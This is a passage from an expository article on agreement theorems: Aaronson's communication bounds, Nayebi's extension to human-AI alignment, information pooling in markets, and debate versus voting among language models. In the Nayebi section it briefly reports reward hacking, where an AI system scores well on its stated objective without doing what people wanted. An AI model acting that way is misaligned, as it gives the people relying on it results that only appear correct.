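If the agents do not yet (ε, δ)-agree, the gap between their posteriors is larger than ε with probability above δ, so the mean square of the gap is more than δε². The mean square of agent 2's posterior is therefore higher than that of agent 1's by more than δε². Agent 2 then announces her posterior, and if they still do not agree, the mean square of agent 1's new posterior is higher than that of hers by more than δε². The mean square keeps rising in this way until they agree. Since no posterior is above 1, the mean square cannot exceed 1, so the agents must agree within 1/(δε²) messages.

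The original ticket example, in which the event is {3,4}, shows the climb. These figures are averages over all nine tickets.

| Announcement | Speaker's mean square | Mean square of the gap | Listener's new mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's first | 2/27 | 1/27 | 3/27 |
| Agent 2's first | 3/27 | 1/27 | 4/27 |
| Agent 1's second | 4/27 | 0 | 4/27 |

If ε and δ are both 1/4, the limit is 1/(1/4 × 1/16) = 64 messages. If both are 0.1, it is 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000. Halving the failure chance doubles the limit, and halving the tolerance quadruples it.

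The same argument can reduce the limit of a thousand messages. If the event's prior probability is z, each agent's posterior averages z, so its mean square is at least z². The mean square is also at most z, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 never makes it larger. The mean square can therefore rise by at most z − z² in total, which is never more than 1/4. This divides both limits by four, from 64 and 1,000 messages to 16 and 250.

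### Why nobody can predict the reply

The averaging step in this proof also explains Hanson's result that disagreement is unpredictable. If Bob says 5% for quantum computers and Alice answers 90%, the probability averages 90% over the states in which she would have said 90%. Bob's next estimate depends on which part of that set he is in, so it must also average 90% over the whole set. An outsider who heard the conversation but had no private information would always adopt the latest speaker's number.

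The announced numbers therefore behave like a random walk in which the expected change at each step is zero. Aaronson uses this to explain his limit. While the agents disagree, their estimates move in steps of roughly ε between barriers at 0 and 1, and such a walk usually reaches a barrier after about 1/ε² steps.

When people argue, one person's estimate often stays higher than the other's. Bob might say 5%, hear Alice say 90%, say 5% again and hear 90% again. Polemarchakis's construction showed that agents with a common prior could produce this transcript, but they would have thought it very unlikely. After Bob's first 5%, the chance that Alice replies with at least 90% is at most 0.05/0.9, or 1/18, since a higher chance would pull the average of her reply above 5%. By the same reasoning, the chance that Bob then returns to 5% or less is at most 0.1/0.95, or 2/19. The chance of both is below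 0.6%, and the chance of this exchange happening twice in a row is less than 1 in 29,000.

A single conversation could therefore end far from agreement through bad luck, but this could not happen often among Bayesians with a common prior. They would also start a conversation expecting to come close to agreement. Aaronson notes that real opponents generally don't expect to convince each other or be convinced.

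### Shorter messages and larger groups

A posterior is a real number, so writing it out exactly might take infinitely many digits. Aaronson's rounded messages need only two bits each. They compare the speaker's estimate with that of an outsider who has no private information. Both agents can calculate the outsider's current estimate because they know everything the outsider knows. Each says "high" if her estimate is more than ε/4 above the outsider's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

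If the agents are more than ε apart, at least one of them is more than ε/2 from the outsider. Either that agent says "high" or "low" and moves the outsider's estimate by at least ε/4, or the estimates shift substantially before that agent's turn. In both cases the mean square of someone's estimate rises. Only three people's mean squares can rise, so the number of messages is still at most a constant times 1/(δε²). The proof's constant is 3,072, which allows almost 200,000 messages when ε and δ are 1/4, but Aaronson did not try to reduce it.

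Agreement takes unusually little communication. Communication complexity studies how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem, and in its standard problems the agents have to find the value of a function of their combined observations. If each has observed n bits and the function is chosen at random, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to n even to approximate that value. Agents who only want to agree can settle on any common number, as the agents with two fair coins did when they both said 1/2.

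Aaronson also gave a limit for N agents who can speak only to their neighbours in a network. Let d be the network's diameter, the largest number of links a message must cross to get from one agent to another. The agents pass estimates outward from one member to everyone else, then back again, and repeat. Every pair (ε, δ)-agrees after a number of messages proportional to

Nd²/(δε²).

The factor N reflects the number of messages needed to reach everyone. The factor d² arises because two distant agents can disagree by ε even if neighbours on the path between them differ only slightly. That path has at most 2d links, so some pair of neighbours must differ by at least ε/(2d), and the mean-square argument depends on the square of this gap.

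The shape of the network therefore matters a great deal. If a hundred agents all talk through one central member, d is 2 and Nd² is 400. If they form a ring and each talks only to her two neighbors, d is 50 and Nd² is 250,000.

### Slow dialogues and fast ones

The ordinary dialogue can really need almost 1/ε² messages. In Aaronson's example, each agent privately tosses a row of fair coins and scores each one +1 or −1. Call agent 1's scores x1, x2 and so on, and agent 2's y1, y2 and so on. They want to estimate

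1/2 + 2ε(x1 + x1y1 + y1x2 + x2y2 + …),

with any result below 0 replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1.

Ignoring those replacements, agent 1's estimate starts 2ε above or below 1/2, because he knows x1, and agent 2's starts at 1/2. She learns x1 from his first announcement, which removes that difference. But she can now also work out x1y1, which he cannot, so their estimates again differ by 2ε. When she announces hers, he learns y1 and can then work out y1x2. Each message removes one difference and creates another of the same size until the coins run out. With the replacements, the gap stays above ε as long as both estimates are in the middle of the range. If ε is 0.001 and δ is 1/2, Aaronson's formula gives about 1,900 messages.

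He also describes an "attenuated" protocol for the same problem. Each agent sends one batch of bits reporting the coins, and the later a coin comes in the row, the more likely its bit is to be random noise. This is meant to avoid an abrupt end to the conversation. When the reliability of the reports falls from one coin to the next, it adds disagreement proportional to the square of the fall. One fall from full reliability to none adds 1 on this scale, whereas ten falls of a tenth add 10 × 1/100 = 1/10. By Aaronson's calculation, two messages are enough, and their length depends on δ but not on ε.

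A different protocol avoids the delay in this example, so the example does not show that agreement is ever inherently slow. To prove that every protocol needs a minimum amount of communication, Aaronson used two agents who each hold a random whole number from a large range and want to estimate the average of the two, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. To agree within a tolerance of ε, each must send a number of bits proportional to log(1/ε). For a tolerance of 0.01 and a failure chance of 0.1, his proof shows that each agent must send at least five bits. He left open whether any problem requires about 1/ε bits under every protocol.

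### The cost of the calculations

A short conversation is little use if computing each message takes billions of years. If a state consists of 10,000 bits, the prior covers 2^10,000 states, and an exact Bayesian may have to consider all of them. Aaronson asked whether agents with limited computing power could still behave like Bayesians.

Aaronson first had to define success, because agents who ignored all their evidence and always said 1/3 would agree at once. In his test, a referee with unlimited computing power knows the true state and reads the transcript. The agents pass if the referee can hardly tell them from perfect Bayesians following the same protocol.

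Aaronson assumed that the agents can evaluate the quantity of interest in any given state and can draw random states from those that either of them would consider possible before the conversation. The agents also add the random noise described earlier to their announcements. Perfect Bayesians who added this noise would still (ε, δ)-agree within 2/(δε²) messages.

Before the conversation, agent 1 samples states he considers possible. For each of these, he samples states that agent 2 would then consider possible, then for each of those, states that he himself would consider possible, and so on. This produces a tree with one level per message. During the conversation, he uses the tree to estimate how likely each announcement would have been in each sampled state, and gives more weight to the states that fit what he has heard.

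The number of samples does not depend on how many bits the agents have observed. But each further message multiplies it, and the samples must be large enough to keep errors from building up through the tree. The running time is therefore exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even when ε and δ are both 1/2, the bound is more than 2^36,864 calls to the two basic operations, far more than the number of steps needed to go through all 2^10,000 states in the earlier example one by one.

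Aaronson expected better analysis to reduce the computation required, and he noted that real agents, unlike those in his model, can probably sample states that fit what they have heard. His result shows that the difficulty of reaching agreement need not grow with how much the agents know, but it does not give a usable procedure. Later researchers obtained practical protocols by replacing Bayesian agents with agents that only have to be calibrated.

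Aaronson found that neither communication nor computation had to be a fundamental obstacle to agreement, so he attributed disagreement to differences between people's priors. He had argued that these differences must have come from somewhere, but he concluded that a common prior is not a useful idealisation for explaining disagreement. He suggested that a person's prior is partly what makes her who she is. His example is Shakespeare's Julius Caesar, who goes out on the Ides of March because a man who thought himself in danger would not have been Caesar.

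### Many objectives and no common prior

Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, extended Aaronson's approach to agents whose priors differ. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asked how long people and capable AI systems would need to coordinate on human preferences. The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026), models this as agreement among N agents, some human and some artificial, about M objectives such as honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every state a score from 0 to 1. The agents exchange estimates of these scores until each pair's estimates for every objective are within the tolerance with the required probability.

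The model has finitely many states and assumes that the agents are honest, update by Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of each other's partitions. The agents do not need a common prior. The distance between two priors, ν, is the sum over all states of the absolute difference between the probabilities they assign. If there are two states, and one agent gives them 70% and 30% while the other gives them 30% and 70%, then ν is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

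Nayebi's procedure has two stages for each objective. The agents first exchange estimates, dividing their cells more finely as they learn, until their beliefs are compatible with some single prior. They then adopt that prior and continue with Aaronson's protocol. If D is the number of states in the largest problem, the total number of messages is at most proportional to

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term covers the search for a common prior. According to the proof, if the agents continue to disagree, at least one agent's partition becomes finer after a number of messages proportional to N. No partition can have more than D cells, so the N agents can make at most about ND such refinements. Multiplying the two gives a number of messages proportional to N²D for each objective.

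The main difference from Aaronson's result is that the bound depends on D, the number of states. If two agents have each observed 50 bits, there can be 2^100 states, or about 10^30. With a common prior, 1,000 messages would bring them within 0.1 of each other, with a 10% chance of failure. Without a common prior, the bound is on the order of 10^30 messages.

The claim that disagreement must keep refining someone's partition seems to need a further assumption. Hanson's two astronomers have the same data but different priors about whether the universe is infinite. Neither learns anything from hearing the other's estimate, so neither partition is refined, and no single prior is compatible with both beliefs. It is hard to see how the first stage could end for them. The procedure could work if the agents' combined observations determine the scores, since the agents could then share enough to remove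 the effect of their priors.

Nayebi also gives lower bounds. For some objectives and priors, any protocol needs a number of bits at least proportional to MN² log(1/ε). Agents who share a prior could talk through a central member, and with ε and δ fixed, the number of two-bit messages they needed would grow only in proportion to N. If the bound is right, the factor N² must therefore come from examples in which the agents' priors differ.

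A further bound includes D. It applies to agents who first establish a common prior by a particular method and who start with partitions linked in a single chain of overlapping cells. It also requires that no single bit change the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor. Some problems of this kind need a number of bits at least proportional to

MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)).

For this class of methods, the extra communication needed when priors differ grows with both the distance between the priors and the number of states. This does not rule out a method outside the class that needs less communication.

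Nayebi concludes from these results that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should choose a short list of objectives. But the general lower bound grows only in proportion to M, the number of objectives, so making the list ten times as long raises the minimum number of bits tenfold. The number of bits becomes prohibitive when M is enormous, as in Nayebi's example of about one objective for every state.

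Limited computing power makes the dependence on D much worse. In slides for a June 2026 talk, Nayebi reports that the agents' running time can grow exponentially with the number of states. Some problems force this growth on protocols that use sampling trees like Aaronson's, because the agents must find rare but very important states. Nayebi connects this to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its stated objective without doing what people wanted, and recommends concentrating tests on the states where a mistake would be most dangerous.

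## When agreement guarantees accuracy, 2011 to 2022

Aaronson's agents reach similar estimates after relatively few messages, but those estimates may not reflect most of their evidence. Whether they do depends on how the agents' observations are related and on the question being answered.

### Evidence that is independent given the answer

Suppose that an event has a prior probability of 1/2. Agent 1's evidence raises his probability to 0.7, and agent 2's raises hers to 0.8. Their signals (what each has observed) are independent given whether the event happened, so someone who already knew whether it had happened could not use agent 1's signal to help predict agent 2's. Two laboratories that test separate samples on separate equipment might come close to this.

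The pooled posterior is easiest to calculate with odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Agent 1's odds are 0.7/0.3 = 7/3, and agent 2's are 0.8/0.2 = 4. Since the prior odds are 1, these are also the likelihood ratios of the agents' signals, meaning how many times more likely each signal is if the event happens than if it does not. If the signals are independent given whether the event happens, the ratios multiply, so the pooled odds are 7/3 × 4 = 28/3. This is a probability of about 0.90, compared with 0.75 from averaging the two opinions.

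With any other prior, the agents must divide the product by the prior odds, or they count the prior twice. If the prior were 20% (odds of 1/4), the same two posteriors would give pooled odds of 112/3, or about 97%. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each signal adds a fixed weight to the log-odds, whatever the other agent has seen.

Agent 2 therefore doesn't need to know what agent 1 saw. If two of agent 1's signals lead to the same posterior, they have the same likelihood ratio, and agent 2 would respond to both in the same way. These exact ties, which left the agents with coins and dice stuck, cause no problem here. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if any number of such agents state their posteriors in turn, they all hold the pooled-information posterior after one round.

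Independence given the answer is different from ordinary independence. Two fair coin tosses are independent, but once someone knows that the results differ, seeing one reveals the other. The two agents who might have seen the same toss also lack independence given the answer, so they cannot combine their odds by multiplying them.

### When posteriors become common knowledge by any route

The one-round result assumes that agents state exact posteriors in turn. In *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning*, Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2013) proved a result for any kind of communication, including private messages and published averages. They assume that the event has a prior probability of 1/2 and that the agents' signals are independent given whether the event occurred. All signals are drawn from one distribution if it occurred and from another if it did not. If communication makes all the posteriors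 common knowledge, the agents agree on the posterior they would have reached by pooling their information. They add that the proof also works for signals of different quality.

Their proof uses the weights that signals add to the log-odds. Let M again be the smallest commonly known event, and let x be the agreed posterior. In each of agent 1's cells in M, his posterior is x, and it is the average of the pooled posteriors in that cell. So the pooled posterior averages x whatever the weight of his signal, and is therefore uncorrelated with that weight across M. The same is true for every agent, so the pooled posterior is uncorrelated with the sum of all the weights. But the pooled posterior always rises with that sum, so they can be uncorrelated only if neither varies. The pooled posterior must therefore be x throughout M.

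Mossel and colleagues also considered signals whose weights are merely uncorrelated given the answer. In that case, if the n agents agree on a posterior, the answer they favour is wrong with probability at most

4D/(n + D),

where D measures how noisy the signals are. For yes-or-no signals that are right two-thirds of the time, D is 8, so a thousand agents would be wrong at most 3.2% of the time. However, they might still not reach the pooled posterior. In one example, each agent has an ordinary noisy signal and a random bit, and the answer is whether the sum of all the bits is odd. The agents share only their noisy signals and agree on a belief that is probably right, although their bits would have made them certain.

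Agreement about actions is a weaker guarantee of accuracy. Mossel and colleagues describe a "Senate" of a hundred agents who pool their signals and whose choice everyone else then copies. If the Senate instead has three members, and every agent has an independent signal that is right two-thirds of the time, the Senate's majority is right with probability 20/27, or 74%. An outsider who sees the Senate's choice has odds of 20 to 7 in its favour. Her own signal can shift those odds only by a factor of two, so she copies the Senate even if her signal favours the other choice. Even with a million outsiders, the whole group would be wrong 26% of the time.

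If the outsiders stated probabilities, those whose signals supported the Senate would say 85% and the others 59%, and the group would soon learn the answer. Mossel and colleagues prove that common knowledge of the best action is enough for large groups to learn the answer if private signals can be arbitrarily strong in both directions, because a few agents then have enough evidence to disagree with the majority.

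### Questions that a market can answer

Traders who profit from their information may hide it for a while, so a market could fail to pool evidence that honest agents would pool easily. In *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, Ostrovsky (2012) found that whether this can happen depends on the security being traded. For securities he calls separable, the price in every equilibrium converges to the value traders would expect if they pooled their information. For any other security, there is a common prior and an equilibrium in which the price does not converge to that value.

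A security here is a contract whose payment depends on the state. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024), in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*, call a security non-separable if some prior makes every trader expect the same value v in every possible state, even though the security's actual value is uncertain. Otherwise, the security is separable.

The two-bit question violates the condition. Suppose two traders each see one of two fair coins, and a security pays one dollar if the coins land differently. Each trader expects 50 cents whatever she sees, but the security is worth either nothing or a dollar. Other questions about the same coins do not have this problem.

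| Security | Expected value after seeing heads | Expected value after seeing tails | Separable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays $1 for each head | $1.50 | $0.50 | Yes |
| Pays $1 if both coins land heads | $0.50 | $0 | Yes |
| Pays $1 if the coins differ | $0.50 | $0.50 | No |

The first security is additive, meaning its value is the sum of the traders' signals. Suppose that under some prior, every trader expected the value to be v whatever signal she saw. The value would then be uncorrelated with each signal, and so with their sum. Since the value is that sum, it would be uncorrelated with itself, which is possible only if it never varies. The same argument works for any value that always rises with a sum of signals, and Ostrovsky shows that securities of this kind are also separable. Mossel and colleagues' proof has the same structure, with the weights as the signals.

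The second security, called an Arrow–Debreu security, pays out in only one state. A trader who can rule out that state expects a payout of zero. If all traders always expected the same positive payout, none could ever rule out that state. Since their combined information identifies the true state, the paying state would have to be the only possible one.

*Designing Informative Securities* (2012) shows that separability is also the exact condition under which myopic traders, who state their current expectations, always pool their information, so it matters for honest conversations as well as for markets. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that almost every prior leads to the pooled answer even without separability. Separability extends this guarantee to the remaining priors, including those that people create on purpose by making coins fair.

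This guarantee is also fragile because, as Galanis and Mikhalishchev point out, a small change in the traders' private information can make a separable security non-separable. As a remedy, they propose letting traders buy extra signals, which makes nearly all securities pool information once the signals are cheap enough. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) found that even separable securities can fail to pool information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that uncertainty. The outcome can then depend on the opening price, which an uninformed market maker sets. They report that an experiment with prediction markets confirmed this.

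### Signals with diminishing returns

Separability guarantees that exact agreement is accurate, but real agents usually stop when they are close to agreement. Frongillo and colleagues looked for a condition under which approximate agreement also implies approximate accuracy. They used informational substitutes, which are signals that each become less valuable once the other is known. Yiling Chen and Bo Waggoner had developed this concept in *Informational Substitutes* (2017).

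At any point in a dialogue, there is a set of signals that agent 1 could still have received, given what both agents have said, and a similar set for agent 2. Frongillo and colleagues call this pair of sets a rectangle. The tables of pooled posteriors in the earlier examples are rectangles. An outsider with no private information knows only that the agents' signals lie in the rectangle.

Their condition, rectangle substitutes, requires that in every rectangle, agent 1's signal reduces expected squared error by no more for agent 2 than for the outsider. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Let p1 and p2 be the agents' posteriors, o the outsider's and r the pooled one. With all averages taken over the rectangle, the condition is

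average of (Y − p2)² − average of (Y − r)² ≤ average of (Y − o)² − average of (Y − p1)².

The left side is what agent 2 would gain from learning agent 1's signal, and the right side is what the outsider would gain. A little algebra turns this into a simpler form:

average of (r − p2)² ≤ average of (p1 − o)².

The condition therefore requires agent 2's inaccuracy to be at most the average squared distance between agent 1's estimate and the outsider's. If agent 1 gives the same estimate whatever he has seen, that distance is 0, and agent 2 must already hold the pooled posterior. With two fair coins, the distance is 0 but agent 2's inaccuracy is 1/4, so the condition fails.

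The condition must hold in every rectangle, because a signal can be a substitute overall and a complement once part of it is public. In an example from Frongillo and colleagues, two agents see the same fair coin flip, and each also receives a private bit. The bits match 90% of the time after heads and 10% of the time after tails. The agents estimate the probability that the bits differ. Both say 10% after heads and 90% after tails, so they always agree, but the pooled posterior is 0 or 1. Over all signals, the inequality holds, with 0.09 on the left side and 0.16 on the right. In the rectangle where the coin has landed heads, it fails because the left side is still 0.09 but the right side is 0.

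### From close agreement to accuracy

Frongillo and colleagues say that two agents ε-agree if a quarter of the mean squared gap between their posteriors is at most ε. The quarter makes this their mean squared distance from the midpoint. Under rectangle substitutes, agents who ε-agree at the end of any protocol have a mean squared distance from the pooled posterior of at most

10 × ε^(1/3).

In the proof, agent 2 hypothetically learns agent 1's signal in two steps. The scale from 0 to 1 is divided into N bands, each no wider than 2/N, and agent 2 first learns only which band contains agent 1's posterior. If g is the mean squared gap between the agents' posteriors, the boundaries can be placed so that the two posteriors fall in different bands with probability at most N√g, because a randomly placed boundary rarely separates two nearby numbers. Agent 2 can therefore usually guess the band from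 her own posterior, so learning it changes her posterior little, with a mean squared change of at most 2N√g.

Second, agent 2 learns the rest of agent 1's signal. This would reduce the expected squared error of an outsider who knew the band by at most 4/N², because agent 1's posterior can vary by at most 2/N within a band. Rectangle substitutes ensures that agent 2 gains no more than the outsider. In the two-coin example, by contrast, agent 2 learns nothing from the band and everything from the rest of the signal.

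The two contributions add up to 4/N² + 2N√g. More bands reduce the first term and increase the second. Setting N to about g^(−1/6) gives a total of about 6g^(1/3), which is less than 10ε^(1/3) because g is at most 4ε. Applying the argument to each possible transcript and then averaging extends the bound to the end of any conversation.

The bound is very loose. A squared distance between probabilities is never above 1, so the formula rules out nothing unless ε is below 1/1,000. For a Bayesian, the mean squared distance from the pooled posterior can never exceed 1/4, the value for the two coins, and the formula improves on that limit only if ε is below (1/40)³, or 1 in 64,000. The agents' posteriors would then typically differ by less than 0.8 percentage points (the square root of the mean squared gap). To guarantee a typical distance of at most ten points from the pooled posterior, the agents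 would have to agree to within about 0.006 points.

Agents who know that their signals satisfy the condition can do much better with a simple exchange. Frongillo and colleagues show that if both state their initial estimates rounded to the nearest multiple of some step size, the mean squared distance between each agent's updated estimate and the pooled posterior is at most the step size squared. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 therefore guarantees the same ten points and takes four bits per agent. The nearly fair dice, for which even whole percentages concealed almost everything, violate the condition.

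The theorem also covers small violations of the inequality. If the left side exceeds the right by at most δ, averaged over any division of the signals into rectangles, the bound becomes 10ε^(1/3) + δ. When two agents may have seen the same toss of a biased coin, they agree exactly, but their mean squared distance from the pooled posterior is about 0.0017, so δ must be at least that large. For two fair coins, δ is at least 1/4 and the theorem gives no guarantee of accuracy.

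Substitutes also make agreement more stable and prevent the sudden disagreements that Aaronson warned about. Under rectangle substitutes, agents who are close enough to agreement are also close to the pooled posterior. Further conversation cannot increase their expected squared distance from it, so they must stay fairly close to each other.

Squared distance may be the wrong measure for rare disasters. If one agent gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 in 10 billion and another gives it 1 in 100, the squared gap is tiny, but few people would say the two agents agree. Frongillo and colleagues therefore extended their theorem to a wide class of error measures, including one based on the logarithmic score, which treats such a gap as large. The definition of substitutes changes with the error measure.

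### Counting what the agents have lost in bits

Kong and Schoenebeck independently proved a similar result with a shorter argument, which they presented in a 2017 tutorial and wrote up in 2022. They assume that signals are independent given the answer, and they measure both agreement and accuracy in bits of information about the event. The information in a signal is the average amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the event.

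Suppose that after some conversation, no agent's private signal would add more than ε bits to what is already public. Kong and Schoenebeck treat this as approximate consensus, because each agent's posterior must then usually be close to that of an outsider who sees only the public information. They prove that the n agents' signals together contain at most nε bits that the conversation has not revealed.

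Their proof compares two quantities: how much the signals reveal about each other, and how much they would reveal about each other to someone who knew the answer. Write I(X;Y) for the information that signals X and Y provide about each other, W for the answer, and a vertical bar for what is already known. The difference between the two quantities, called the interaction information, can be written in two ways:

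I(X;Y) − I(X;Y | W) = I(Y;W) − I(Y;W | X).

If the signals are independent given the answer, I(X;Y | W) is zero. The left side is then I(X;Y), which cannot be negative, so the right side cannot be negative either. Y therefore provides no more information about the answer to someone who knows X than to someone who does not. Together, the two signals provide at most the sum of the information each provides alone.

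The agents who reached 0.7 and 0.8 illustrate this. If their yes-or-no signals are right 70% and 80% of the time, the signals provide 0.119 and 0.278 bits separately, a total of 0.397, but only 0.355 bits together. The 0.042-bit difference is the information each signal gives about the other. For two fair coins, the interaction information is minus one bit, because each coin gives no information about the other until the answer is known and then determines it completely.

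The last step is to show that conversation preserves this property. An announcement depends only on the speaker's signal and on what is already public, so it narrows down that speaker's signal without linking it to anyone else's. The signals therefore remain independent given the answer, and the unrevealed information is still at most the sum of what each agent has left to reveal, which is at most nε.

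This bound is much more useful than the cube root. Near even odds, a private signal that adds 0.01 bits typically moves a posterior by about six percentage points. If each of the two agents has at most 0.01 bits left to contribute, the conversation has left out at most 0.02 bits. By Pinsker's inequality, which converts bits into distances between probabilities, the outsider's posterior is then typically within about eight percentage points of the pooled one. The bound also holds for rounded messages if the conversation reaches approximate consensus in Kong and Schoenebeck's sense.

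The two conditions are different, though both papers use the word "substitutes". Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease, and that two tests never miss it but each wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, independently of the other. One positive result raises the probability of disease to about 9%, and two raise it to about 50%. The second test reduces expected squared error more than the first, which violates the rectangle inequality, since the left side is about 0.0041 and the right side is only 0.0008. But the tests are independent given whether the patient has the disease, so two doctors who each see one test and exchange exact posteriors reach the posterior based on both tests in a single round. Rectangle substitutes is sufficient for accurate agreement, but this example shows that it is not necessary.

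### Which real evidence qualifies

Two noisy readings of one quantity are the clearest case of substitutes. Suppose that the temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and that two thermometers have independent, bell-curved errors with the same standard deviation. The first reading reduces the expected squared error from 4 to 2, and the second reduces it only from 2 to 4/3. If agent 1's thermometer shows 24 degrees and agent 2's shows 26, they initially estimate 22 and 23, because each gives equal weight to the reading and the prior mean. On hearing "22", agent 2 can work out that the other reading was 24, and she announces the pooled estimate, 23.3. This is higher than both first estimates because two high readings together justify moving further from the prior mean than either does alone. Mossel and colleagues credit Peter DeMarzo and others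 with proving that agents with signals of this kind also pool their information when they communicate through a social network.

Real readings often share errors, for instance when both thermometers hang in the same patch of sun, so the errors are not independent given the temperature. If the agents know how strongly the errors are correlated, they can allow for it, because each estimate still reveals a reading. This is harder when they don't know whether their sources overlap, as with the two doctors who may have read the same trial. Although the doctors' conclusions may be substitutes, the names of the trials are complements, because it takes both names to tell whether the doctors read the same one.

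Two halves of a proof are complements. Suppose there are ten possible lemmas. Agent 1 has shown that a conjecture follows from one of them, agent 2 has proved one of them, and all pairs of lemmas are equally likely. If the lemmas match, the conjecture is proved. If they don't, its probability is 1/2. Whichever lemma each agent has, the chance of a match is 1/10, so both agents give the conjecture a probability of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. They can repeat this number forever, even if their lemmas match and they have a complete proof between them.

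A dialogue can still succeed when the agents' information is complementary. If the proof is already written and each agent checks one half, the question is whether both halves are correct, which resembles the security that pays if both coins land heads. An agent who finds an error announces a probability of 0, while one who finds none announces a higher probability, which tells the other that this half is sound. A probability can easily convey whether a half is correct, but it cannot identify one of ten equally promising lemmas, as the other case would require.

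Paying traders can make it harder to pool signals that are complements. Kong and Schoenebeck consider a market with a logarithmic score in which agent 1 trades first and last and agent 2 trades in between, and assume that traders may hide information but not mislead each other. Agent 1 does best to reveal his signal at once if the signals are independent given the answer, but to wait if they are unconditionally independent, like the two coins, because his signal is then worth more once agent 2's is public.

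Most evidence probably falls between the thermometer and lemma examples. Witnesses, forecasters and medical tests often report on the same fact, which makes their evidence partly redundant, but each may also provide information that is useful only when combined with another's. Frongillo and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is quite strong, and Mossel and Tamuz warn that models of this kind have very limited implications for real life. Agents who suspect that their evidence is complementary can also ask each other for more than a probability. For example, the two mathematicians need only name their lemmas, which takes four bits each.

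## Debate between language models from 2023 and whether it beats voting

Language models can easily exchange more than probabilities, because they write out their reasoning as text. In multi-agent debate, which researchers have used since 2023, several instances of a model each answer the same question, read the others' answers and revise their own.

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and a program uses these probabilities to draw one at random. The same model can therefore reason differently and reach different answers when asked the same question twice. If 60 runs in 100 end with the same answer, the model has about a 60% chance of giving that answer, but the chance that the answer is true may be very different.

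### How a debate runs

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the debate procedure using copies of ChatGPT. Each copy first answers alone. A program then pastes the other copies' full responses into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated answer. The program can repeat this step for any number of rounds.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Agent 1 makes an algebra mistake and counts 225 gems, while agent 2 correctly counts 595. After they read each other's working, agent 1 changes its answer to 560 and agent 2 keeps 595. In the next round, both answer 595.

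Debate among three copies of a language model over two rounds raised the share of correct answers on simple arithmetic to 82%, compared with 67% for one copy and 69% for a majority vote among three. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, debate scored 85%, one copy 77% and a majority vote 81%. The four-point lead over voting on GSM8K is about as large as the margins of error. Debate also raised accuracy on exam questions from 64% to 71%, but Du and colleagues did not report a majority vote for that test. The debating copies wrote at least two answers each, so they used more computation than the voting copies.

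These results are for a 2023 model on tests that are easy for newer models. Du and colleagues also found that the group sometimes reached the right answer even when every copy had started with a wrong one, which no vote could achieve. The copies almost always converged, though nothing guarantees it. Prompts that made the copies slower to change their answers led to longer debates and better final answers.

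### What separates a debate from an announcement dialogue

Agents in an announcement dialogue each have private evidence and state an exact posterior, but in a typical debate between language models, every copy of the model reads the same question and has no private evidence. Each copy's answer is sampled at random from the answers it might have given, so the other copies cannot use it to rule out states the way agent 2 ruled out ticket 4.

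Ideal Bayesians with the same information would have nothing to tell each other, because they already know everything that follows from it. Language models do not, so one copy may find a step that another missed, and the second copy can check that step once it has read it. This gives debate a possible advantage that the agreement theorems leave out. But debate cannot supply a fact that none of the copies has. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a test in which three instances of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert, were given the same text and debated whether it supported a claim. The debates helped in some tasks but not in others.

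Debates also end differently, since many programs stop as soon as the answers match or take a majority vote after a fixed number of rounds. But matching answers may still change if the debate continues. In the earlier dialogue that ran 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4, a program that stopped at the first match would have returned 1/4 instead of 3/4.

### Voting among independent answers

*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (Sakai, Song and Larson, 2026) describes majority voting, which needs no discussion, as the default way to combine repeated samples from a model. If a question has two possible answers and each sample is independently right with probability 0.6, a majority of five samples is right 68% of the time, and larger groups do better. With more than two options, the correct answer can win with fewer than half of the samples, as long as it is the most common. If the model's most likely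 answer is wrong, however, taking more samples makes the vote less likely to be right.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) asked how much of the benefit of debate comes from having several answers to count. They ran five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks and compared the accuracy of one copy, a vote on the copies' first answers, and a vote after debate. The table shows average accuracy for the version of debate in which every copy reads all the others' answers.

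| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Majority vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting did better than debate for both models, and extra rounds of debate did not help. For Qwen, voting's lead came from arithmetic (99% against 76% for two-round debate) and GSM8K (94% against 89%). Two-round debate was slightly ahead on the other five benchmarks taken together, at about 70% to 69%. For Llama, voting was ahead on those five as well.

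The results were similar for a larger Qwen model, which scored 94.3% on GSM8K by voting and at most 94.0% by debate. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies different professional roles, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and voting scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272.

The way a program reads the answers can change which method appears better. Choi and colleagues told each copy to put its final answer in a fixed format, whereas the 2023 study used rules to find the answer in free text. With the older rules, Qwen scored 75% on GSM8K by debate and 67% by voting. With the fixed format, it scored 89% by debate and 94% by voting. Some of the original gain from debate may therefore have come from debate making answers easier for the program to read.

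### Why the expected belief stays the same

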